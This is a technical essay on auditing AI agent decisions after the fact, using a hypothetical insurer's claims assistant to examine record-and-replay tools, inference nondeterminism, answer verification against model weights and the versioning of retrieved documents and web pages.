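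Web archives often have to loosen their matching because scripts put random numbers in addresses. An agent's requests can contain similar noise, such as a timestamp or a session number, and agrepl's roadmap includes fuzzy matching. But approximate matching is much more dangerous for prompts. Two 20,000-character versions of the insurer's prompt could differ by a single character, with one saying that the customer reported the damage after 30 days and the other after 31. They would be almost identical by Levenshtein distance, which Jawa uses to match web addresses, but under the insurer's 30-day rule they should lead to different decisions. It's safer to ignore only named fields that are known to carry no meaning.

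Exact matching can reject sound replays, though. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o-based agent in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. They executed the agent's saved code again in a fresh copy of the apps. A replay passed if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original, and 42 did. In 25 of the 29 failures, the first difference was in text about when a login token expired. When they let those 25 continue, 24 reached the correct final database and test results, and the other didn't finish.

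### Stopping or calling the live service

When an archived page lacks an image, the reader can usually still follow the article. A missing reply does more damage to an agent run, because the harness adds each reply to the next prompt. Without the policy clauses, the insurer's harness couldn't build the next request correctly, and every later step would depend on the error. Stopping when something is missing is therefore a better default for an agent than for a web page.

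The alternative is to query the live service, as the Wayback Machine sometimes does for missing parts of a page. ActiveGraph has a permissive mode, the default when it loads a run, which sends any model request without a match to the live model and logs the answer as a new event. Its strict mode stops at the first difference. NovaFabric also has a permissive option, which warns the user, records the divergence and continues, sending some kinds of model call to the real provider. Even without this option, NovaFabric's mocked replay reports network connections but doesn't block them, so agrepl gives a firmer guarantee that nothing from live services has entered the replay.

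Live leakage is harmless if the auditor knows about it and the software marks the new replies. Otherwise the auditor could mistake an answer from today's model for part of a run from eight months ago.

Web archives could borrow the strict approach for pages that people want to use as evidence, and refuse to display a page once any request fails to match. This would prevent errors like the wrong headlines on CNN's front page, but it would also reject many good copies, because modern pages request advertisements and traffic counters that the copy doesn't need.

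### Changing one word

Suppose the insurer's system prompt says "Reject doubtful claims" and the auditor wants to know whether that instruction decided the outcome. The auditor changes "Reject" to "Refer" and starts a replay. The harness builds its first prompt with the new word, and the recorder finds no saved request with the same text, so it either stops or sends the new prompt to today's model. The later saved replies don't help, because all four requests begin with the changed system prompt.

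A recorder that matches requests only by order would be worse, because it would return the old replies without sending the new wording to any model. The harness would close the claim again, and the auditor might conclude that the instruction made no difference.

agrepl's *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay* invites developers to "tweak prompts, and re-test instantly". This can test whether the surrounding code still works, but not whether the new prompt is any better, since a saved reply was an answer to the old one.

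### What saved replies can answer

Some "what if" questions can be answered without a model. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) sets a strict test, under which a replay can support an alternative decision only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative depends on. In the insurer's run, some changes pass this test and others fail.

| The auditor's change | Saved material that still applies | What has to run |
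|---|---|---|
| Payments tool refuses to close a claim without approval | First three model replies, policy clauses, weather page | The new tool code, then the model |
| Weather page for the correct town | First two model replies, policy clauses | The model from its third call, and any tools it uses |
| One word of the system prompt | Tool results, if the model makes the same tool calls | The model from its first call, and any new tool calls |

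In each case, the recorder can return saved replies up to the change and let the agent continue live from there. SymTrace works this way. Luan and colleagues tested it on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting a task from the beginning reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying the saved steps up to a chosen point raised this to 80.78%.

Nearly a third of the plain reruns therefore went differently with nothing changed. If the insurer's auditor changed a word, ran the whole task once and saw the claim accepted, the new word might not be the reason. To find out, the auditor would need repeated runs with and without the change.

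### When the agent makes a new request

When a replay runs a live model, the model may make a tool call whose result nobody recorded. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "mock" mode that gives a new model the tool results from an old investigation, then checks whether it reaches the same conclusion. This is an easy way to compare models if the new model needs only the old results. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of replies isn't enough if the agent makes different calls, and that the tester must decide in advance how to handle calls that don't match the record.

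In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how soon this problem arises when someone changes the model partway through a run, using agents that were fixing bugs in real software. Gonuguntla repeated each agent's recorded commands to rebuild its working environment as it was 30% or 70% of the way through the run, then let either the same model or a different one continue. The rebuilt environments matched the originals in 707 of 708 cases, judging by whether each command reported success or failure as before.

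When a different model took over at the earlier point, 74% to 77% of runs diverged at the next action. When the same model continued, 35% diverged there in one set of runs and 6% in the other. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the saved steps still described a situation that the new run reached.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's saved run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. There were only five such cases because these small models solved hardly any of the tasks. Changing one word is also a smaller intervention than changing the model, so the insurer's saved tool results might stay usable for longer. But the auditor can't know that in advance and needs some way to answer new requests.

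For software repair, that is fairly easy, because the whole project fits in a container that anyone can rebuild. The insurer would need a copy of its policy documents as they were at the time, the old weather pages and an imitation of the payments company. Khatchadourian advises resetting such a simulation between attempts. Otherwise, the claim would already be closed when the second attempt began.

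*Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns that a simulator and the software that grades its results can miss the same problems, so an improvement measured in simulation may not be real. It recommends confirming the improvement on a small amount of live traffic. This check helps the insurer test a new version of its assistant, but an auditor can't use it to check a decision that the old version made eight months ago.

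### Payments, emails and deleted files

Repeating a payment or an email during a replay would send a new one, so the recorder returns the service's saved reply instead of contacting the service. The payments call appears to succeed, but no claim closes and no money moves. The replay therefore shows only what the payments company replied. To find out whether the company closed the claim, the auditor has to check the company's records.

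A stand-in also skips the tool's code, which may contain the fault. Chawla and Koul's six runs are small reconstructions of accidents. In one, a tool took the refund amount from the order number. In another, a request to sell about $1,000 of shares led to the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each reconstruction includes a corrected tool that blocks the harmful action.

When saved responses replaced every call, the test gave the same result for the faulty tool and the corrected one, because both runs returned the saved bad result. Chronicle can instead return the model's saved reply and run the tool's current code on it, which distinguished the faulty tool from the corrected one in all six cases. The researchers then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and Chronicle caught every one that let the recorded harmful action through. They wrote the accidents, corrections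 and tests together, so these results don't show how many unfamiliar faults the method would catch.

Chawla and Koul recommend running a payments tool live only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can't affect anything real. NovaFabric sorts tools by their effects, such as reading data, changing data or acting on an outside system. When a tool's result doesn't come from the capsule, the tool runs live only if the operator has set the flag for its type, and the capsule's policy can still forbid it.

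The flag for reading data can lead to live leakage, even though it seems harmless. If NovaFabric had kept only a digest of the policy search's result, it would have no text to return, and a live search would find the current policy.

A missed call is more serious. Chronicle records only the points that developers have marked in their code, and it runs unmarked calls live during replay. If a developer forgot to mark the payments call, each replay would contact the payments company again. Cutting off the network, as agrepl does, prevents this, but the agent's code could still delete a file on the machine.

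### What the recorder misses

A proxy records only what crosses the network, so it misses the date, which the insurer's harness reads from its own computer to apply the 30-day limit. If the auditor replays the run eight months later, the harness reads the new date and may reject the claim as late before it calls the model. ActiveGraph avoids this by requiring the agent's code to take times and random numbers from the log, but the insurer would have had to write its harness that way from the start.

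Agents that run commands on their own machine depend even more on such details. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeated the commands from 111 coding-agent runs and got exactly the same results for 80. Most of the mismatches were in the text that commands printed, such as random tokens or lists whose order varied. In the runs that did not replay exactly, the median first mismatch came at step 26, so a test of only the first few steps would have passed many of them.

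A replay can also match the original in every message and still produce a different result. Liu and Lu found this in the remaining four of their 29 failed replays. The printed output and test results all matched, but the simulated phone app's database contained different rows because the replay hadn't restored the state of the random-number generator. When they reset the generator before every interaction, all four databases matched, and the number of runs that passed rose from 42 to 68.

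They then took a run that had passed every check both with and without the resets, and added the same request for a password-reset code to each version. The replies were identical, but the databases differed afterwards. In the insurer's case, a replay could receive the same "claim closed" message while a local tool wrote something different to the claims database. To detect this, the insurer would have to save the relevant database entries as well as the messages.

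The recorder also misses everything that happens inside the provider's systems, such as a web search that the provider runs itself. Even if the replay returns every saved reply exactly, the auditor might not know which weather page the model had read.

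## Can the model be run again and give the same answer?

Someone has to rerun the model on the saved inputs to find out whether it would reject the claim again. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the answer more repeatable by making the software take the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt can still produce different text, because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

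### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers do a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1004 and rounds it to 1000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs first, the total is different:

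(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

The exact sum is 1012. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more realistic example. Eight floating-point numbers that should add up to exactly zero produce 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

Language models run mostly on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate at the same time and can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that the software that generates text hardly ever adds numbers in the order they arrive, so the cores' timing doesn't explain the varying output, though engineers often blamed it. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical in every bit.

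The order depends on how many other people are using the server. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is more efficient. A large batch gives each core enough work to do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum between several cores and then add their partial totals, as in the calculation with pairs. The insurer's prompt might share a batch with three requests at night and two hundred at noon. The rounding would then differ, and the insurer has no way of knowing what else was in the batch.

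Most of these differences have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can switch which one ranks first. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but in the insurer's case a near tie could be between "reject" and "refer".

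### Software that fixes the order

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. The hardest operation to rewrite was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. Depending on how busy the GPU is, ordinary software may divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 or into a different number of pieces. The new kernel always cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

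This makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 42 with the new ones. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34%, and recommends the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A company that answers thousands of customers a day might accept that delay for decisions about claims but not for questions about opening hours.

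SGLang can also repeat answers at temperatures above zero. It computes the random part of each token choice from a number called a seed, so the same input and seed always produce the same token. The insurer would have to save the seed with the prompt.

Some models perform worse at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the coding model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of software bugs at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model did equally well at both of its temperature settings. In *Behavioral Consistency in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points when the temperature fell from 0.7 to zero. A deployer would therefore have to test its own system before choosing a temperature to suit the auditor.

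Somebody still has to switch on deterministic operation. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, lists the feature as disabled by default. vLLM, a rival program, has a similar feature, which its *Batch Invariance* page describes as a beta version. An earlier edition of that page limited the feature to NVIDIA's H- and B-series chips, but it now also works on older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel chips. The developers have checked it on many open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and two from OpenAI.

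Batch invariance hasn't always worked outside the developers' own tests. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version of it on several small models, and every model's output still varied with the batch. They didn't test the model the developers had used. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 chips, even with batch invariance on, but passed on other hardware. The insurer would be wise to run the same prompts repeatedly on its own machines, under light and heavy load, before promising an auditor that the answers will repeat.

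Even when the feature works, it removes only the effect of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, may give a different result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of GPUs also altered the responses. The effect was largest in models that write out their reasoning, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. So the record needs to name the type and number of chips and the exact software versions, and somebody needs to keep such a machine working, much as archives preserve old browsers.

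The insurer also has to use deterministic mode for the original decision. An auditor who switches it on eight months later will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the customer got. In the Feynman test, the deterministic software's answer could have matched at most 78 of the 1,000 originals.

### How small differences grow over a run

When an agent runs, a single different word can lead to a different tool call and so change every later prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs by coding agents, covering three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first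 searched a single file and put the new code where it broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed such splits but did not prevent them. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, two runs of the same task typically first differed at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero. Overall scores varied just as much at zero. In ten runs on one scaffold, the share of tasks Qwen3-32B solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding may not explain all of this variation, because the agents' tools can also behave differently from run to run.

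*WatchPoint* (2026) compared web-development agents with and without a simulated user who gave feedback only after a first attempt had failed. The first attempts therefore had the same set-up in both conditions, with the same model at temperature zero. Even so, 113 of 980 tasks passed on the first attempt in one condition and failed in the other. With a second model, it was 104 of 820. If the insurer's assistant varied as much, an auditor who repeated a run once would see a different outcome in about one case out of eight or nine.

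Some agents vary much less between runs. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeated 20 tasks five times each at temperature zero, with fixed random seeds. The typical pair of runs had the same structure, and the average difference was 0.05 on a scale where zero means no difference. The measure compares the agents' steps, so their wording may have varied more.

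Khatchadourian's work on financial agents suggests that where a model runs can matter as much as which model it is. The first version of *Replayable Financial Agents*, from January 2026, covered 74 combinations of model and task at temperature zero. It reported that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters repeated their output every time, while those with 120 billion or more were far less consistent. But the small models ran on local machines, and most of the larger ones ran in the cloud. One small model, Granite 3 8B, ran in both settings. It repeated its output every time when run locally, but on IBM's cloud service it was in a group that did so 50% to 90% of the time. This would be expected if the load on a shared server caused much of the variation. The revised paper analyses 2,957 runs in 12 configurations and omits some of the earlier statistical claims, including an estimate that the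 largest models need 3.7 times as many test samples.

A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), used newer models and recorded more detail. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases, half about suspicious transactions and half about faulty data. Agreement is the share of a case's runs that match the most common result, so a case scores 33% even if all three runs differ.

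| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools called, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The scores in the last row are close to the minimum. In one case, all three Sonnet runs called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem to a human. But one run worded its search of past repairs differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. The insurer's assistant could have the same problem if it searched the policy for "ceiling leak" in one run and "storm damage to roof" in another, and so read different clauses before deciding.

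Two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated everything exactly in eight runs of each valid case. Their task was easier because every case required the same four lookups.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,140 runs. Six models each made ten attempts at 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their inputs. For vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", input similarity fell to 0.52. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. An auditor who repeats the insurer's run should therefore compare the payments calls, not the wording of the letters.

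In Yagubyan's tests, 60% of the splits between runs began in the first two steps, but most of the tasks took only two or three tool calls, so there were few later steps in which runs could differ. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place medical orders, offers better evidence that runs split early. In three of its four set-ups, runs that differed typically did so from the first action. With a Llama model, repeated runs of the same case often differed in whether the agent placed an order. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent had declared itself finished.

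Yagubyan found that runs with unusual tool sequences were more likely to fail, but that differences in the inputs had no clear effect on success. Many of these differences were trivial, like "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignored capitals. This is consistent with Khatchadourian's example, in which all three runs also reached the same decision. An auditor has to look at what each search returned to find out whether a difference mattered.

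Neither study measures the effect of rounding alone, because Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 and Khatchadourian left the hosted models on their default settings. The studies show how much agents vary in ordinary use, which is what an auditor will face unless the insurer took special care to limit the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that live tools could add more variation unless someone fixes or replays what they return.

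When an exact repeat is impossible, the auditor can still sample the decision many times, as in Shah's method, to see whether the rejection was typical or a fluke. A few runs aren't enough. If the model rejects this claim three times out of four on average, there is still about a 6% chance that ten runs would all be rejections.

### Checking an answer without generating it again

An auditor who has the model's weights can also test the saved answer without generating a new one. The auditor gives the model the saved prompt and answer, then compares each token in the answer with the probabilities the model assigns at that position. An early difference can't change the tokens that follow, because the model processes the saved text instead of generating its own. This test is also faster than generating the answer again, since the model can process many known tokens at once.

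If the answer came from that model at temperature zero, each saved token should be the one the model gives the highest probability, or very nearly tied with it. For the answers about Feynman, the check should accept both "Queens" and "New York City". A token with a very low probability suggests a different model, a different prompt or an altered answer. Before using the check, the auditor has to run the same model on different chips and under different loads to learn how much the probabilities vary, and then set the check's limit just above that variation.

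At higher temperatures, the software often picks a token other than the most probable one, so the auditor needs the seed. SGLang uses the seed to compute a random number for every possible token, adds it to the model's score for that token, and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor can recompute these numbers and check that the saved token's total is at or near the highest. Without the seed, the auditor can only judge whether the whole text is about as probable as the model's usual output, which is a much weaker test.

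This kind of check is better at detecting the wrong model than at detecting a small change to the text. A different model's word choices would probably differ from a long answer in many places. But if the right model gave "refer" and "reject" almost equal probability, somebody could swap one for the other and the check would accept either word. A pass also doesn't prove that the saved answer was the only one, because the insurer could have run the model with fifty seeds and kept the answer it liked best.

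The auditor also needs everything the model had read or written before the answer, including its reasoning. If the provider returned that reasoning only as a summary or in encrypted form, the insurer's record lacks the necessary text, and only the provider could run the check.

### Who can run the model again

With a hosted model, the insurer can resend the saved requests for as long as the provider offers the model. But the model's name doesn't show whether the same system is answering, because the provider may send requests with the same name to different models or different chips. In the *DFAH-Bench* tests, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 always returned the model name requested, but Khatchadourian warns that identical settings don't establish that the provider did identical computations.

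The insurer's own log may be wrong as well. In Khatchadourian's older runs with Claude models, the log listed the temperature as zero, but the requests omitted it, so the provider's default applied. An auditor who trusted the log would have tried to reproduce the runs with the wrong setting.

Once the provider retires the model, the insurer can only replay the saved replies. Sending the old prompt to the successor shows how the successor behaves but doesn't explain the original decision. The provider could still run the retired model if it had kept the weights, along with software and chips that can run them. If customers can complain for a year or more, the insurer should get a written commitment from the provider that, for that whole period, it will either keep the model available or keep its weights and run them for an auditor on request.

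Running a model again is less informative when its reasoning is withheld, even while the model is still available. In the Django example, the runs diverged inside the model's reasoning, before it had called any tool. Bjarnason and colleagues could find the exact token where this happened because they had the full text. If a hosted model that withholds its reasoning had done the same, its customer would have seen two different searches and perhaps two similar summaries, with no way to tell where the runs diverged.

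| | Hosted model, still available | Hosted model, retired | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Can send the requests again, without knowing the exact weights, chips or load | Can only replay saved replies | Can repeat the run exactly if it used deterministic mode and kept the whole set-up |
| Provider | Can run known weights, and can include the full reasoning if it kept it | Can do so only if it kept the weights and a working system | Has no special advantage if the deployer ran the model itself |
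| Outside auditor | Can do what the deployer can, and more only with the provider's help | Depends entirely on the provider | Can run the model and check saved answers independently |

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid most of these problems. It needs to store only one copy of the weights for each version of the model. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, roughly as much as the key-value caches of four long runs. The insurer should also save a digest of the weight files, because names are unreliable here too. One of Khatchadourian's local models was recorded as `granite3.3_latest`, and "latest" could refer to a different file next year.

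Open weights are less helpful if another company hosts the model. Bjarnason and colleagues used Devstral 2, whose weights are public, through a service run by its maker, Mistral, so they didn't control the chips or the server load. The insurer would be in the same position if it rented such a model. But the insurer or its auditor could download the weights and check the saved answers against them, which neither can do with a closed model.

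## Can retrieved documents, search results and memory be kept as the system saw them?

To rerun the model or check its saved answer, an auditor has to give it the text it received the first time. In the insurer's case, some of that text came from a search of the policy, a weather site and a note from an earlier conversation. The insurer can keep each of these in more or less detail, and the auditor needs much more detail to answer some questions than others.

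### Four things a record might keep

Suppose the auditor reads the whole policy and finds a third clause that counts a leak as storm damage if a storm made the hole. The clause would have helped the customer, but the assistant's search didn't return it.

| What the insurer keeps | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Address of the document | Where the text came from |
| Full document, as it was that day | Whether the third clause was in force |
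| Passages given to the model | Whether the model had read the third clause |
| State of the index, with the query | Why the search left the third clause out |

An address is the weakest of these, because the insurer can put a new policy at the old address. The full document and the passages together show that the clause existed and that the model never received it, but not why. The clause may have been missing from the index, the searchable copy of the documents that the software prepares in advance. Or it may have been indexed but ranked third when the software returned only two passages. The auditor needs the index from that day to tell which.

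A full document can also mislead an auditor about what the model read. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on hard research questions using a fixed collection of web documents. The documents averaged 5,179 words, but to save money the researchers gave the model only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in the first 512 tokens. An auditor with the full documents would find the answer and might conclude that the model had overlooked it. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%.

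### How a search chooses its passages

Before anyone searches, the software splits each long document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, which can cause a search to miss a clause. If the third clause's heading fell at the end of one passage and its text at the start of the next, both passages might look like poor matches for a question about leaks.

The software then compares the passages with a query. One common method uses an embedding model to convert each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The model converts the query in the same way, and the software ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. With either method, the language model receives only the first few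 passages in the ranking.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25 and 70.1% when it searched with an embedding model. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% correctly with BM25, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents. Most of its wrong answers with BM25 therefore came from failing to find relevant documents. Newer models probably write better queries, but an auditor should still check whether the search missed something before concluding that the model misread what it found.

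With BM25, a passage's rank can change even if nobody edits it. In a simplified version of the method, a word's weight is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 passages, of which 10 mention "storm" and 50 mention "leak":

- "storm": ln(1000/10) = 4.6
- "leak": ln(1000/50) = 3.0

For the query "storm leak", a passage with only the word "storm" outranks one with only the word "leak". Then the insurer starts to sell storm cover for boats and adds 1,000 passages that all mention storms but not leaks:

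- "storm": ln(2000/1010) = 0.7
- "leak": ln(2000/50) = 3.7

The order reverses, although both of the original passages are the same as before.

Vector search doesn't have this problem, because the distance between a passage and a query doesn't depend on the other passages. But new passages can still push old ones out of the top results. Chen and colleagues expanded their collection from 100,195 documents to 9.8 million, which is nearly a hundredfold increase, though the paper calls it tenfold. The share of relevant documents that their best embedding model placed in the top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because the larger collection gave it better estimates of which words are rare.

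### What the insurer would have to version

To repeat a search exactly, the insurer needs the index as it was that day, the query, the number of passages returned and any filters, such as the customer's type of policy. If the software ranks the passages a second time with another model, the insurer needs that model too.

Keeping only the original policy files isn't enough. The insurer may since have changed the length of the passages it splits them into, or switched to a new embedding model whose vectors aren't comparable with the old ones. Many large indexes use approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the collection. Its results can depend on the order in which the software added the passages, so an index rebuilt from identical files might return a different clause.

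Copies of the index take fairly little storage. If each vector has 1,000 four-byte numbers, the vectors for 100,000 passages take 400 megabytes. A full copy every night would take 146 gigabytes a year, and saving only the changes would take much less.

The embedding model may be harder to keep if another company hosts it and later retires it. The insurer could still repeat the old search if it had saved the query's vector. But the auditor couldn't try a new query, such as "storm damage to roof", to see whether different wording would have found the third clause.

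An insurer that doesn't want to keep old indexes could log the top 100 passages from each search with their scores, even though the model receives only two. An auditor could then see from the log if the third clause had ranked third. But if the clause wasn't among the 100, the auditor still wouldn't know whether it had been in the index.

### Searches on a commercial search engine

None of this is possible for a commercial search engine, because users receive only a short list of results, not the index behind it. The index covers a large part of the web and changes constantly, and the company doesn't disclose its ranking method. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of agents that search with both text and images, used Google results from a paid service that doesn't disclose which version of the ranking model produced them. The researchers could record only the provider, the query, the time, and each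 result's rank, address, title and short extract.

If the insurer's assistant had found its weather page through such a service, a similar log could show that a page for the wrong town came first, but nobody outside the search company could explain why.

Users of a search service can at least save its responses. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety risks, saves each search response under a fingerprint of the query, the settings and a date limit. The limit excludes anything published after 15 April 2026. Later runs send only new searches to the live service. The researchers have published the saved responses and advise anyone who reruns the benchmark with a later date limit to publish theirs too.

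Saved search responses help only when the agent words its searches as it did before, and Khatchadourian's agents often didn't. Limiting searches by publication date doesn't guarantee that the agent sees the same text either, since the owner of a page published in March can still edit it in May.

### Opening a cited page later

An auditor who has only the address of the weather page will probably open it. Suppose the site first published an automatic reading of 4 millimetres of rain for that night and later corrected it to 40. The auditor would see heavy rain and conclude that the assistant had misread the page. This is equivalent to a temporal violation in a web archive, because the auditor is judging a decision from one date against evidence from another. As with CNN's headlines, the page may show no sign of the mismatch.

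A web archive's copy could mislead the auditor in the same way if the archive saved it after the correction. A digest of the text the model received would let the auditor pick out the right copy, if the archive has one. A digest of the whole HTML file would be less useful, since advertisements and other changing parts can make the file differ between visits.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly cited pages stop supporting an agent's work. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a suitable bag for under $75. A judging model reads the agent's finished work and checks its claims against the live pages it cited. The researchers had the same finished work judged three times. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30.

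The score covers the whole piece of work, so it doesn't show what share of the pages had changed, and some of the fall may come from variation in the judge. Prices and availability change faster than most of what an insurer would look up. But the insurer's auditor arrives after eight months rather than one, which gives the pages more time to change.

*LongSearchEval* (2026), another test of search agents, notes that cited pages can also redirect, disappear or become blocked. It treats a repeat visit to a page as a new observation and publishes saved excerpts to preserve some of the earlier observations.

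### Publishers that block archives

Some sources are now less likely to be in a web archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun to block the Internet Archive because they feared that AI companies would use it to collect their articles as training data. By May, more than 340 local news sites were limiting the Archive's access, including sites owned by McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). No publisher confirmed to the reporters that an AI company had taken its content from the Wayback Machine.

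The blocking extends beyond the United States to European media, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. In November, *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) described similar pressure on free encyclopaedias, software directories and open scientific repositories.

Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocking to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. Publishers have a real interest in being paid for training data, but the blocking also harms people who need to know what a page once contained.

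For a storm claim, a local paper may be the only publication to report which streets flooded that night. If the assistant had relied on such an article and the insurer had kept only its web address, the auditor would depend on the paper having kept the article online and unaltered.

The insurer could use the Internet Archive's Save Page Now to copy each public page as the assistant reads it. This would give the auditor a copy that the insurer doesn't control. But it would probably fail on sites that block the Archive. On other sites, the copy may differ from the page the assistant read, because the Archive's crawler makes its own request.

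### Tests that freeze the web

Changes to web pages also make it hard for researchers to compare AI agents, because two agents tested a month apart may find different material. Some researchers now replace live search with a fixed collection of documents.

To build theirs, Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of web research. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to find pages that supported the known answers, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking the results. The researchers dropped 137 questions because they couldn't download every page that o3 had cited, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. They kept 830 questions and added many pages that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer, to make the search harder.

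With a fixed collection and the same search software, a query should return the same documents each time. Researchers can then change only the model, or only the search method, and measure the effect. Runs can still differ because the agent may write different queries. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers similar repeatability through a free search service over large public collections of web pages.

Some researchers consider 100,195 documents too few to be realistic. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduced BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which it describes as a search through tens of millions of Wikipedia documents. *CORE* (2026) used the same test with a collection of 6,083,989 documents, taken from a Wikipedia snapshot of 1 November 2023 with redirects and very short articles removed. The difference may come only from how documents were counted, but an auditor would need to know which preparation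 steps the insurer had used as well as which files it had started from.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) froze part of the web for each of 89 research tasks. Its system, RetroSearch, lets agents search and read pages downloaded in advance. The typical number of pages ranged from about 10,000 for tasks checking a claim to 111,000 for tasks gathering evidence. The researchers report that agents did about as well with the frozen pages as on the live web. A large enough frozen copy can therefore probably replace live search for measuring average performance, though individual runs may still go differently.

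An auditor who reran the insurer's system would need a similar stock of pages, because the model might open different ones the second time. No insurer would store 10,000 pages for each claim, but many claims could share one dated collection of weather reports.

FutureSearch, the company behind RetroSearch, also uses frozen pages to test forecasting. Its latest benchmark asks agents to predict the outcomes of 2,386 questions that have already been settled, so an agent with live search could look up the answers. Similarly, if an auditor reran the insurer's assistant with live search, the assistant might find a later report on the storm damage and accept the claim. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the original run should have done the same.

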